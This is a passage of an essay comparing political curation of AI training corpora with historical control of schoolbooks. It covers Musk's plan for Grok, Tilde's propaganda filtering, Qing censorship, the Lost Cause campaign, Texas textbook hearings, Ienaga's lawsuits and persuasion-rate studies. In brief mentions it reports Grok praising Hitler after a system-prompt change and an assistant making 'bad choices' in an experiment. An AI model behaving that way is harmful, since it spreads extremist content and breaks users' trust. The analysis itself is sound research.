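Vice President JD Vance took the complaint further in a December 2026 speech at Samford University in Alabama. Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026) quotes him as saying that the creators of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". According to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he alleged that developers build these views directly into the models' answers.

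Talk Radio 1190 also quotes Larry Ward, who runs a technology company and agrees with Vance. Ward says AI "came to life during peak woke" and that Silicon Valley programmed it accordingly. He proposes giving models a wider variety of sources and viewpoints, which is a form of curation.

Molloy (2026) replied in the New Republic article *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance had exempted Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". Molloy treats Vance's speech as the latest use of an old complaint about liberal bias in the media.

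Vance has a point about the answers, since most of the assistants that Stray and colleagues tested pleased liberals more than conservatives. His explanation is less convincing for the corpus. Open corpora built by separate teams lean the same way, so the engineers' own beliefs may have little to do with it. Opinions in Silicon Valley could matter more in post-training, where people write or choose the example answers. Ward's wider variety of sources would not change those examples.

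Molloy's objection concerns consistency. If an owner's politics are a danger in an AI model, it shouldn't matter which politics they are.

### A developer that filters out Russian propaganda

Some developers openly choose a political viewpoint for their corpus. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain that they blocked sites linked to propaganda because Russian state media pollute the web with falsehoods. Latvia's media regulator and others have banned sites of this kind.

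The team still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in what was left. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents, but only around 0.2 per cent of the model's training text, because Russian makes up less than 4 per cent of that text.

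This method is imprecise because the program grouped documents by subject, not by opinion. A Russian historian's attack on Stalin, an appeal against the invasion of Ukraine and a defence of gay rights would presumably all have been removed along with the propaganda. The model therefore has less Russian text, whatever its viewpoint, from which to learn how Russians argue about these subjects.

Nobody can yet say whether deleting the documents worked. Bergmanis and colleagues tested grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, and had people count linguistic errors, but those tests don't show whether the model would repeat Kremlin claims less often than a model trained on the deleted documents. The case does show that a small team can make a political choice about a corpus with little effort and explain it in one paragraph of a technical paper.

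### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the assistant Grok, announced the most ambitious plan in June 2025. He was unhappy with some of Grok's political answers and said they repeated the established media. He wrote on his social network X that xAI would use the next Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. He also asked X users to contribute "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

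The rewriting is feasible, since NVIDIA has already used a model to paraphrase large amounts of web text. Correcting the content was a new aim, and it would let whoever wrote the instructions decide what counts as an error and what counts as missing. The model doing the rewriting would also have learned from the uncorrected web, so it might preserve the slant that Musk wanted to remove.

xAI demonstrably changed Grok's system prompt that summer. In early July it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI deleted the instruction. In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the code that feeds instructions to Grok on X, which had been active for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. If so, the episode involved no change to Grok's training text.

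Smaller changes to Grok's system prompt evidently worked as fast, but did not always move its answers in the direction Musk wanted. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its published system prompt. Between May and 11 July, its answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly social questions such as abortion.

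Musk also turned to the training data because system prompts, though quicker to change, were unreliable. In July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to find a system prompt that avoided both extremes, and had failed because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised that xAI would be far more selective about the training data for its next base model.

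It is hard to establish whether xAI carried out the plan. Its published description of Grok 4 lists public internet data, data from other companies, data from users and contractors, and "internally generated data". The last category is broad enough to include either a rewritten corpus or a set of mathematics exercises. In the test by Stray and colleagues, Grok's ordinary answers pleased conservatives and liberals almost equally. That result could come from the corpus, the post-training or the prompt, and outsiders cannot tell which.

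Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is the closest thing to a visible result. It opened with about 885,000 articles that Grok had written or adapted, many of which closely followed Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis, of Cornell Tech, compared the two encyclopaedias and found that articles on elected officials and controversial subjects had changed more than the rest. Grokipedia therefore shows which parts of a reference work change most when it is corrected to Musk's taste. Grok 4 was pretrained before Grokipedia appeared, and xAI has not described the pretraining data of its later models in enough detail to show whether they learned from it.

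The encyclopaedia could also influence other companies' models. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia in some of its answers. As with the Pravda network, a citation shows that a search tool found the page, not that a model had trained on it. But the articles are public, neatly written and in the style of Wikipedia, which several quality filters score highly. If crawlers collect them, OpenAI, Google and others will decide whether to keep them, and Musk will have no more say than any other website owner.

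## How control of shared teaching texts was fought over

Musk plans to gather human knowledge, correct it and issue the corrected version. In eighteenth-century China, an emperor did something similar with books. Later disputes over schoolbooks in the United States and Japan were also about who could choose or edit a text that many people would learn from. Historians can follow these disputes closely because the people involved left edicts, pamphlets, hearing records and court judgments.

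### The Siku Quanshu and its banned books

The Siku Quanshu, or Complete Library of the Four Treasuries, is a vast collection of Chinese writing that the Qianlong emperor commissioned in the early 1770s. Local officials gathered books from across the empire, and an editorial office in the capital decided what to do with each one. Bai, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, report that the project involved over 3,800 scholars. The titles they handled met one of three fates:

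| Fate | Titles |
|---|---|
| Copied in full into the library | About 3,500 |
| Listed in the catalogue but not copied | About 6,700 |
| Banned | About 3,100 |

In *The Formation and Evolution of Book Censorship in the Qing Dynasty*, Wang (2024) gives a lower figure of more than 2,400 banned titles and adds that the court demanded changes to another 400 or 500. The surviving lists differ slightly and may be incomplete.

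The emperor's dynasty, the Qing, was Manchu and had taken China from the Ming in the previous century. Books about that conquest could make readers doubt his right to rule a mainly Han Chinese population. Bai and colleagues found the highest shares of banned titles in chronicle history, imperial decrees, military strategy and some kinds of religious writing. About 72 per cent of the bans concerned a book's content, and the rest applied to all works by a condemned author.

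In Wang's account, the purge grew out of an appeal for rare books. In 1771 the emperor told provincial governors to buy useful books at the going rate, and to copy unprinted manuscripts and return the originals. The governors sent in mostly recent titles. The emperor suspected that the governors and owners were holding back older works out of fear. The fear was reasonable, since his reign saw some 80 prosecutions over offensive writing. In 1773 he publicly promised that no owner would suffer for a few flaws in an old book, and called himself "honorable enough to be trusted by the whole world". But he also secretly told the governors of Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two rich provinces with many scholars, to destroy anything offensive. By 1774 the provinces had reported more than 10,000 titles, none of them offensive, and he lost patience, named ten senior officials and demanded an explanation.

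From then on, officials searched for forbidden books as well as rare ones. They collected suspect copies and the carved wooden blocks used to print more. Governors sent these to the capital, where the emperor's Grand Council reviewed them and destroyed whatever it judged offensive. The banned titles then went to every province so that officials could look for other copies.

The search seems to have produced little until the governors began rewarding people for taking part. In 1776 the governor of Jiangxi reported more than 8,000 scrolls or chapters after offering owners double the market price. The emperor used this figure to shame the governors of Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Zhejiang's governor then sent education officials who were waiting for posts to search their home districts, and promised to rank them for vacancies by the number of books they handed in. His province delivered 1,319 books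 in three months.

*Into Buddhism, Yet Hardly an Escape* (Lin, 2025) reconstructs a case from 1775 in which ambition may also have played a part. On a visit to a monastery in Guangdong, a regional commissioner had monks open a sealed cabinet and found an anti-Manchu book by Dangui, a monk who had died in 1680. According to a later anecdote, the commissioner's son urged him to report the book because it might earn him a promotion. The emperor ordered officials to destroy all of Dangui's works, and they also replaced the clergy of his lineage in several monasteries and investigated the family of a dead prefect who had helped publish him. Then it emerged that the emperor's own household had printed some of Dangui's writings in the Buddhist canon and given monasteries more than a hundred copies. The Grand Council kept the scriptures and removed only Dangui's name and writings.

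Neither Wang nor Lin describes any court or hearing where an owner could defend a book. People hid books instead, and some traded in them. A pedlar named Xu Jingguo bought up suspect titles in towns and villages and sold 15 volumes to the authorities for 1.5 taels of silver. Wang examined the stock of a family of printers in Sibao, a remote mountain district, and found that 12 of the 77 titles were banned. Wang suspects that the government's generous prices encouraged printers there to produce more banned books. That is plausible, but a list of titles doesn't show who bought the books.

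Historians disagree about how closely the library and the bans were connected. According to Wang, the historian Kent Guy treats the search after the 1774 edict as separate from the collecting of books for the library. Wang accepts the separation but thinks its aim was to destroy books rather than to prosecute people. The distinction can't have mattered much to owners, because the same governors ran both searches and any rare book handed in also went to a censor.

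Readers could find out which books were banned, but they could not easily detect changes inside the approved ones. The historian de Weerdt points out in *Isn't the Siku quanshu enough?* that the library's editors altered earlier texts to fit Qing rules without marking where. She searched the library's copy of *Waving the Duster*, a collection of notes from the Song dynasty, for terms referring to foreigners. The results differed vastly from those for a modern edition based on a Song text. Foreigners were a sensitive subject because the Song had fought the Jurchens, whom the Manchus regarded as their ancestors. Scholars have used an electronic edition of the library since the late 1990s, and de Weerdt says most of them have not noticed how much the editors interfered.

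The bans were less durable than the edits, and many banned books survived. Bai and colleagues measured the wider effect using a catalogue of about 161,000 titles published between 1662 and 1949, divided into 50 traditional subject categories. They compared categories that had many bans to those that had few, before and after the campaign. The two groups had followed similar trends before it. Between 1773 and 1839, a category whose share of banned titles was 16 percentage points higher had about 18 per cent fewer publications. Most of the missing publications were unlike the banned books, so the main cause was probably caution among authors and publishers. Officials often searched beyond the official lists, and nobody could be sure what was safe.

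Publication in the heavily banned subjects recovered after the 1840s, when wars and foreign pressure weakened the state. It recovered first in the ports that China had to open to foreign trade. The catalogue includes only surviving books, so lost copies may account for some of the earlier decline, but they would not explain the recovery.

### The Confederate campaign and its printed test

After the American Civil War, many white Southerners taught their children that the defeated Confederacy had fought to defend states' rights rather than slavery, and that enslaved people had been content. Historians call this account the Lost Cause. The United Daughters of the Confederacy (UDC), a women's association founded in 1894, worked to get it into schoolbooks.

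The UDC had no legal authority over schools, so it had to persuade the people who did. Facing South's *Twisted Sources* (2019) describes how the UDC's North Carolina branch did this. At first, members lobbied school systems one at a time. In 1905 the head of the branch's textbook committee announced that four towns and four counties had been removing books she objected to. Charlotte's superintendent had promised that teachers would correct any remaining errors aloud. The following year a new state commission began choosing most of the textbooks, so the UDC had only one body to lobby, and the governor assured the branch that he would appoint people loyal to the Lost Cause. By 1916 the branch was sending the commission its own written approvals and rejections. At times UDC members sat on the state commissions in North Carolina and Texas.

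In 1919 the campaign gained a printed test, Mildred Lewis Rutherford's *A measuring rod to test text books, and reference books*, which set out eleven claims about the war and listed reasons to reject a book. Rutherford, a Georgia educator and former historian general of the UDC, wrote it at the request of the main Confederate veterans' organisation. One rule was "Reject a book that says the South fought to hold her slaves." Others covered books that called Confederate soldiers rebels, described slaveholders as cruel, or featured Northern heroes while omitting Southern ones. A committee of veterans asked school authorities to adopt only books that passed, and asked Southern librarians to write "Unjust to the South" on the title pages of those that failed.

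Rutherford told reviewers not to reject a book merely because it left out their own father or grandfather. She also told them to refuse any book whose publisher promised to fix it later. She had once endorsed a series of historical novels on such a promise, and the publisher had used her endorsement to sell the books without making the changes.

Most of the pamphlet is quotations, many from Northerners, meant to prove the eleven claims. Some of them are doubtful. The pamphlet attributes one remark to the politician Daniel Webster and cites *The Federalist* as its source, but those essays came out in 1787 and 1788, when Webster was a small child.

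The campaign was conducted openly. Anyone could read the test, and Rutherford planned to publish monthly lists of approved and condemned books in the magazine *Confederate Veteran*. In 1920 she attacked textbooks by name in a longer work, which UDC branches used as a blacklist. She saw herself as challenging people who already controlled the schools. In a 1912 speech reproduced by Speaking While Female (1912), she complained that a "Book Trust" controlled the boards of education.

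Pupils were less likely to know that their books had been altered. Facing South reports that national publishers often sold a watered-down history in the South and a more factual version elsewhere. *The Mint Julep Consensus* (Bohan, Bradshaw and Morris, 2020) traces the nickname "mint julep" editions, after the Southern drink, to a 1960s editor whose firm still made all-white books for the South and integrated ones for the North. State committees could demand new wording or pictures and threaten to cancel a contract, and losing one could put a small publisher out of business.

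Black Southerners had the most reason to object, but most Southern states had largely stripped them of the vote. Black schools in North Carolina and Virginia adopted another book, a school history of Black Americans by Edward Austin Johnson, who was born into slavery in North Carolina. The Black historians W. E. B. Du Bois and Carter G. Woodson challenged the racist scholarship of the time, but the dominant white historians dismissed their work as biased.

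The campaign's supporters boasted at the time that presses in both South and North were turning out thousands of books with the true story, according to Civil War Memory's *Long-Legged Yankee Lies* (2009). Good evidence supports their claim of success in the South. From 1911 until well after 1940, North Carolina schools used a UDC-endorsed history that defended the Ku Klux Klan and described slaves as kindly treated.

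The claim about the North is harder to judge. Bohan and colleagues compared how three Southern and three Northern textbooks treated three divisive figures, including the abolitionist John Brown and Lincoln's assassin, John Wilkes Booth. They conclude that Northern textbooks had adopted Lost Cause accounts by the early twentieth century, apparently to please Southern readers. However, six books are a small sample, and Northern authors may have picked up these accounts from other historians rather than adopted them to sell books in the South. Bohan and colleagues also explain that a school of historians led by William Dunning at Columbia University was then teaching a similar view of the years after the war.

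David Saville Muzzey's career is just as ambiguous. The UDC began attacking his 1911 textbook in 1916, yet he went on to write one of the best-selling American school histories of the century. Either the blacklist did him little harm, or his later books gave less offence.

The influence of the Lost Cause on Southern textbooks eventually declined. In a thesis on Georgia, Brown (2023) found that between 1920 and 1991, high school textbooks went from celebrating slavery to recognising its effects on Black Georgians. Better arguments about history had been available for decades, but Brown attributes the change to the civil rights movement and federal legislation, which altered who had power in the state.

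### The Texas list and the Gablers

Southern states turned to statewide textbook adoption partly to keep out Northern views, according to Bohan and colleagues. Most of the roughly 20 states that still had such policies in the 2010s were in the South. In Texas, publishers submitted their books to the state, a committee and then the elected State Board of Education reviewed them, and schools chose from the approved list.

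The process included public hearings, in which private citizens could take part. The best known were Mel and Norma Gabler, a couple from Longview who began their campaign in the early 1960s. Wonder Media Network's audio documentary *Under God* recounts that they disliked the lack of Judeo-Christian values in their son's textbooks and complained to the local superintendent, who suggested they take the matter to the state in Austin. They read the books under review closely and came to the hearings each year with objections to particular passages, often because the passages favoured evolution. In 1980 a *60 Minutes* presenter said that when Norma Gabler spoke, "the education establishment of the state of Texas listens", in a clip included in Wonder Media Network's *The More Sex You Teach…*.

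The rules of the hearings helped a book's opponents. Education Week (1983) reported that only people who opposed a book could testify about it, so the board heard a one-sided account of every book. A committee proposed to replace most of these hearings with appeals, enlarge the textbook committee from 15 people to 27, and make petitioners disclose any ties to organisations or publishers.

Liberals as well as conservatives complained about textbooks. Education Week (1982) names the feminist National Organization for Women and the conservative Daughters of the American Revolution among the groups that did so. By 2002, speakers at Texas textbook hearings came from across the political spectrum. FreedomWorks' *Dozens of Texans Try to Help Write History at Textbook Hearing*, a reposted news report, counts more than 67 speakers on over 150 proposed books. Many agreed that the books needed more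 history. One board member told Education Week (2002) that critics who could not give her a page and a line were wasting her time.

That demand for precision made the hearings useful for finding plain mistakes. In one set of corrections to an eighth-grade history textbook, the publisher agreed that a compass gives direction rather than location and changed the word. It rejected a complaint about the treatment of naval conscription because the cited page did not mention the subject.

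### Whether Texas changed books in other states

People often said that Texas could "make or break" a textbook series, and so decide what children read everywhere. The argument is that a publisher cannot afford to lose such a large customer, so it changes the book to suit Texas and sells that version to everyone because separate editions cost money.

*The Texas Textbook Debate*, an early-1980s television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, put Texas's textbook spending at $60 million out of $1 billion nationwide. That 6 per cent was roughly the state's share of the American population at the time, so its unusual influence must have come from the way it bought books. Where every district chose for itself, a publisher could lose one district and still sell to the next. In Texas, a publisher that failed to get on the state's list could lose most of the state's business for years.

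Publishers responded during the 2002 adoption by changing their books so often that state officials could not keep up and had to ask for written lists of the changes (Education Week, 2002). But Gilbert Sewall, whose American Textbook Council reviews history books, called the changes "minor and cosmetic".

Neither observation shows that children elsewhere read the altered text. The "mint julep" books are a reason not to assume they did, because publishers in the 1960s were willing to print a separate Southern edition when the market was large enough. In 1982 Education Week reported that some people in the business thought Texas had much less power than its reputation suggested, though even they agreed that publishers took Texan opinions seriously. The claim about national influence rests mostly on what publishers and observers believed. Testing it would require comparing the books a publisher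 sold in Texas with those it sold at the same time in another state, such as Ohio.

This kind of influence could also shape a book before it was printed. If an author left out a passage on evolution because it might cause trouble in Austin, there would be no demand for a change and no second version to compare with the first.

### How the board's power shrank and grew again

The Texas legislature cut back the board's formal power in 1995. When the board considered new social studies books in 2014, state law confined its role to checking for factual errors and a few similar matters, according to The Texas Tribune. In 2011 the legislature had also let districts spend state money on books that were not on the list. The Texas House Research Organization, which serves the state's legislators, described a political dispute over the board's authority, in which one side wanted to keep or strengthen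 it and the other wanted to reduce or remove it. It noted that the legislature, the attorney general or the voters could each change the outcome.

Publishers still faced pressure after the law limited the board's grounds for rejecting books. In 2002 the board's chairwoman expected to approve every book, yet publishers were still rewriting theirs. A public dispute over a sentence could cost them sales even if the board could not lawfully reject the book for it. Liberal critics learned to use this pressure too. In 2014 the Texas Freedom Network, an advocacy group, published scholars' reviews that objected, among other things, to the suggestion that the United States was founded on biblical law. Publishers then considered changes.

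The board also kept control of the curriculum standards, which set out what a textbook has to cover, and this may have mattered more than the vote on the books. When the National Center for Science Education had experts review science textbooks proposed for Texas in 2023, the reviewers found that nearly all of them followed the state's standards on evolution and climate change. Where coverage was weak, the reviewers mostly blamed the standards. A parent who objected to a weak chapter at a hearing was therefore objecting to a decision the board had already made with less public attention.

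In 2023 a state law, House Bill 1605, gave the board more power again. It created a new review in which the board approves or rejects teaching materials, and it offers districts extra money per pupil if they choose approved ones. The law also provided for state-owned materials, and in November 2024 the board voted 8 to 7 to approve a state-owned reading programme for primary schools that includes Bible stories. Districts may decline the programme, but it gives Texas more control than a list of commercial books does, because the state no longer depends on publishers to write what it wants. The board therefore began 2026 with more influence over what schools buy than it had in 2014.

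### Ienaga's lawsuits against Japan's licensing system

In post-war Japan, according to the American Historical Association, authors had to follow the government's course guidelines, and publishers could issue a school textbook only with the authorisation of the Ministry of Education. The ministry examined each manuscript and could approve it, refuse it, or approve it on condition that the author made changes. Most authors were liberal or progressive, while conservative politicians repeatedly attacked the books as unpatriotic or biased.

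The historian Saburo Ienaga's high school textbook first appeared in 1947. The ministry approved new versions in 1952 and 1955 only after many revisions, according to International Christian University's *Controversies over the teaching of Japanese History*. In the 1960s it rejected another version. Ienaga believed officials wanted to play down the dark side of the war, and he sued the government three times.

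| Filed | What Ienaga wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Damages for the ministry's treatment of his book in the early 1960s | Partly won in 1974, lost on appeal in 1986 and 1993 |
| 1967 | Reversal of a refusal in 1966 | Won in 1970 and 1975, sent back by the Supreme Court in 1982, dismissed in 1989 |
| 1984 | Damages for changes the ministry required in 1980 and 1983 | Partly won, with a final judgment in 1997 |

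The second suit failed because, by the time the courts returned to it, the government had issued new course guidelines, and overturning the old refusal would no longer have got the book into schools.

In its 1993 ruling on the first suit, the Supreme Court accepted that the ministry could judge a manuscript's content. It held that a refusal would be unlawful only if officials made a mistake that was hard to overlook, such as misreading a passage or the state of scholarship on its subject, and it found no such mistake. Under this standard, officials could win even if most historians would have decided differently.

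The third suit tested the limits of that discretion. The ministry had objected to passages about Japan's conduct in the war and told Ienaga to delete a reference to Unit 731, an army unit that experimented on living prisoners in China. The Los Angeles Times' *A Victory for Japanese History* adds that he had to call the invasion of China an "advance" and remove references to soldiers raping Chinese women.

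On 29 August 1997 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the order about Unit 731 was illegal. Historians had accepted the facts by the time the ministry made its demand (American Historical Association, 1997), and the court called them "established beyond denial" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review). The ministry could ask for corrections, but it could not require a textbook to omit something so well established. The court rejected Ienaga's claims over four other passages (Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, *Controversial Professor*). He had already won on some other points in a lower court.

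The screening system survived the suit. The judges found it compatible with freedom of expression, academic freedom and the constitutional ban on censorship, according to the Japan Times' *Supreme Court backs Ienaga in textbook suit* (1997). They also left officials a softer way to apply pressure. Alongside mandatory conditions, the ministry issued "opinions for improvement", which were formally only advice. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not a Minister of Education's opinions for improvement* (1997) treats such advice as lawful in principle, however poor it may be, unless the author or publisher is in effect forced to follow it. A publisher that needs the ministry's approval for its next book may well follow the advice without being forced, which leaves no grounds for a lawsuit.

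Ienaga could fight the ministry because it told him which passages it objected to. The Qing editors didn't mark their changes, so nobody had anything as definite to challenge. Even with that information, Ienaga's lawsuits took 32 years, and the government had to pay him 400,000 yen, roughly $3,400.

The publicity may have changed textbooks more than the judgments did. *Japanese education, nationalism, and Ienaga Saburo's court challenges* cites an opinion from the 1997 case that schoolbooks should describe what Japan's neighbours had suffered. But the Los Angeles Times reported that references to the experiments and other wartime crimes had already entered textbooks that spring, before the final ruling. The Spokesman-Review attributes the government's earlier retreat over the word "aggression" to pressure from China and South Korea. Ienaga's long campaign had helped start a national debate,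 so his influence is hard to separate from theirs. The pupils who studied from the early 1980s versions had left school long before the court decided that the ministry had gone too far.

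## Whether control of schoolbooks changed beliefs, and how far the comparison holds

The United Daughters of the Confederacy, the Gablers and Japan's education ministry all assumed that schoolbooks shape what pupils later believe. The records of their disputes can't show whether they were right. A government usually rewrites its schoolbooks while much else is changing, so a shift in young people's opinions could have other causes. Better evidence comes from comparing people who had different lessons but otherwise similar lives.

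### China's new politics textbooks

China's provinces introduced a new high school curriculum at different times between 2004 and 2010. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the staggered rollout to measure the effect of the new politics textbooks. The government had published its aims for the curriculum, and the chair of the committee that rewrote the textbooks called the work "an act at the state level". New passages linked the government's authority to the rule of law, praised state-owned companies and warned that markets left to themselves cause instability. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones.

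Pupils who entered high school a year apart could therefore study different books. Cantoni and colleagues compared neighbouring year groups in provinces that had just switched, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not. For example, if trust in officials rose by 0.3 points from one year group to the next where the books changed and by 0.1 where they didn't, the estimated effect would be 0.2. This method, called difference in differences, removes lasting differences between provinces and changes that affected a year group across the country.

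In spring 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. About 94 per cent identified the cover of the textbook they should have used according to the rollout dates, so the provinces evidently kept to the schedule.

| Subject | What the government wanted | Students who had the new textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | More trust in officials | Trusted officials more and thought bribery less common |
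| Political institutions | Support for "socialist democracy" | Saw China as more democratic, but had more doubts about unconstrained democracy |
| Economy | Less faith in free markets | Were more sceptical of markets and less likely to have bought stocks or bonds |
| Identity | A national identity shared by all ethnic groups | No significant change |
| Environment | More concern for the environment | No significant change, with answers moving slightly the other way |

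The attitudes that changed significantly moved by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a modest shift. The students' political activity, such as voting, did not change significantly, though undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to vote.

Economists often express such results as a persuasion rate, the share of people who adopted a view because of a message, out of those who would not otherwise have held it:

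f = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₁ is the share who hold the view after the new lessons, and p₀ is the share who would have held it anyway. Suppose 46 per cent of students trust local officials after the new textbook and 40 per cent would have done so after the old one. The new textbook persuaded 6 of the remaining 60 per cent, a rate of 10 per cent. If the shares were 96 and 90 per cent, the same 6-point rise would mean a rate of 60 per cent. Jun and Lee (2024) point out in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* that a small average change can mean either that the message was weak or that few people were left to persuade. The formula holds only if the message put nobody off the view. If it put some people off, the true rate may be higher.

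The median persuasion rate for the Chinese textbooks was 8 per cent, and more than a quarter of the attitudes and behaviours had rates above 20 per cent. Cantoni and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate of 3 to 8 per cent for the American television channel Fox News.

Parents, friends and the internet also influenced these students, but this would distort the result only if those influences changed along with the textbooks, in the same provinces and for the same year groups. The estimates changed little when the researchers controlled for school spending, changes of provincial leader and local trends. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-government bodies did not rise, so the new textbooks had not just made students more trusting in general.

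It is harder to rule out that students had learned which answers to give without believing them. But many were openly critical, which is evidence against this. Some 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at 3 or below out of 5, and more rated their trust in the police at 2 than at 5. The first survey's response rate was only 18.6 per cent, so the team also gave a paper survey to 347 students who had not answered it. The effect had the same direction in both surveys for 8 of 12 groups of questions, but the results for political behaviour and for faith in ordinary people's judgement were quite different.

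Some of the effect may be ordinary learning, since students who had the new textbooks knew more about China's village elections, and someone who learns that elections exist may reasonably call the country more democratic. The results from one elite university also can't be generalized to all of China. Its students had learned their textbooks unusually well, which would make the effect larger, though their reputation for liberal views suggests the opposite.

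### Evolution in American schools

The Texas board that the Gablers lobbied also sets the state's science standards, and in 2009 it reduced their coverage of evolution. Texas was one of 15 states that did so between 2000 and 2009, while 22 expanded it. Arold (2022) used these reforms in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* to test whether the standards affected what pupils believed as adults.

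States usually change politically before they change their standards, so comparing states directly would prove little. Arold relies instead on the exact year of each reform, which depends on accidents such as the election calendar, the length of board members' terms (up to nine years) and the time needed to draft the text. Pupils who started high school just before a reform should therefore resemble those who started just after it. Arold compared them much as Cantoni and colleagues did, using a score for each state's standards that runs from 0 (no scientific coverage of evolution) to 1 (very thorough coverage).

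Moving from 0 to 1 raised the share of evolution questions that pupils answered correctly in a national test by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 32 per cent. As adults, people taught under the fullest standards were 33.3 percentage points more likely to agree that humans developed from earlier species. That implies a persuasion rate of 79 per cent, far above any in the Chinese study. They were also 0.035 percentage points more likely to work in the life sciences, an increase equal to almost a quarter of the very small average.

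The 33-point result compares the two ends of the scale, so a reform that moved a state halfway would have about half the effect. The result also comes from a survey of only about 1,800 people, and the reported significance level implies a margin of error of more than 20 points either way, so the true effect could be closer to 12 points.

Arold's checks make it unlikely that a wider change in opinion explains the result. The reforms had no detectable effect on religious belief, political attitudes or knowledge of other scientific topics. They also made no difference to what students knew about evolution in private schools, which didn't have to follow the standards, though that estimate is imprecise.

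Religious upbringing still mattered a great deal. People raised as Evangelicals were 29 points less likely to accept evolution than people raised without a religion. The standards had large effects on people raised as mainline Protestants, whose views tended to be moderate, and smaller effects on those raised as Evangelicals or without a religion. School seems to have influenced children most when their families had not already settled the question.

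### Growing up under the Nazis

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) found that the share of committed anti-Semites was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among those born in other decades, after allowing for education and other personal characteristics. Among people born in other decades, the share was 3.6 per cent. The data came from surveys in 1996 and 2006, which asked people of all ages seven questions about Jews. Respondents counted as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution.

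The effect was strongest where prejudice was already common. Voigtländer and Voth matched the respondents' towns with votes for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. They estimate that where support for those parties had been ten percentage points higher, the share of committed anti-Semites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only 0.4 points higher among everyone else. Families may have been part of the reason, since *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), an earlier version of the work, found evidence that parents passed anti-Jewish attitudes on to their children.

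This study isolates the effect of schooling less well than the other two. It compares birth decades, and Germans born in the 1930s shared much more than their lessons, including the Hitler Youth, wartime propaganda, bombing and defeat. No Germans of the same age went to ordinary schools for comparison. Voigtländer and Voth found that radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership did not predict where the extra anti-Semitism occurred, and infer that schools and youth organisations probably mattered more. But both covered the whole country, so the researchers could not separate their effects.

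The ages also complicate the case that schooling changed beliefs. Someone born in 1939 had barely started school when the regime fell, although Voigtländer and Voth cite research showing that prejudice can form before school age. Men born in the 1920s had more years of Nazi schooling but were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. Their explanation is that the most fanatical of these men volunteered for units with very high casualties. Towns with more anti-Semitic activity had fewer surviving men of that age, which supports this explanation.

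Whatever mix of influences produced these beliefs, they lasted for more than fifty years after the state that taught them had gone.

### Whether the pupil is the model or its user

Controlled teaching can therefore change beliefs, sometimes for life. How far this applies to training text depends partly on whether the pupil is the model or the person asking it questions. The corpus is the schoolbook only if the model is the pupil. Otherwise the schoolbook is the assistant's answers, and the corpus is more like the education of the book's author.

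The school studies measured what readers believed years later. The corpus experiments measured what models wrote, which leaves open how much that writing changes users' beliefs. If a choice about a corpus made an assistant favour looser immigration rules in 10 more of every 100 conversations on the subject, and 2 in 100 of those conversations changed the user's mind, the choice would change the minds of 0.2 per cent of the users who asked about it (0.1 × 0.02). These numbers are invented to illustrate how a large effect on a model can become a small one on its users.

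The effects of training data on models can be as large as any in the school studies. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, stories about well-behaved AI cut the assistant's bad choices from 34 to 9 per cent. By the formula above, the stories "persuaded" the model in 74 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen badly. But planted praise for a car brand had almost no effect on the larger assistants. There is no comparable figure for a political stance in a model that has been through full post-training.

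Lessons on one topic also seem to affect people's other beliefs less than they affect a model's. Teaching evolution changed beliefs about evolution but not about politics, whereas training GPT-4.1 on a few hundred answers about economics changed its responses on crime and cultural taste. This contrast is only suggestive, because the GPT-4.1 experiment used fine-tuning, and because Llama's answers about other countries changed little after it was trained on Chinese scripted news.

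### Other influences on the learner

Pupils also learn from parents, friends and newspapers, and they can dislike a teacher or doubt a book. A model has only its training, plus any instructions and search results it gets during a conversation. A training corpus is therefore potentially more powerful than any schoolbook, because it takes the place of the school, the family and the library together. The developer decides how much influence each source has by setting its weight in the corpus.

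But most training corpora already contain competing accounts. A Chinese politics textbook gave one account of the country's institutions, while a web corpus contains millions of accounts, including many that contradict one another. Someone who adds a little text to that corpus is like the author of a single schoolbook, competing with everything else the student reads. Only someone who controls the whole mixture can remove the competing accounts, and developers have mostly used that control to improve models' benchmark scores.

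A model's users, unlike the model itself, have other sources of information, but judging by the evidence from China, these may protect them less than one would hope. The Chinese students could find other views online, and they knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it put in their textbooks. Cantoni and colleagues found that students who used foreign media still responded to the new textbooks about as much as other students did.

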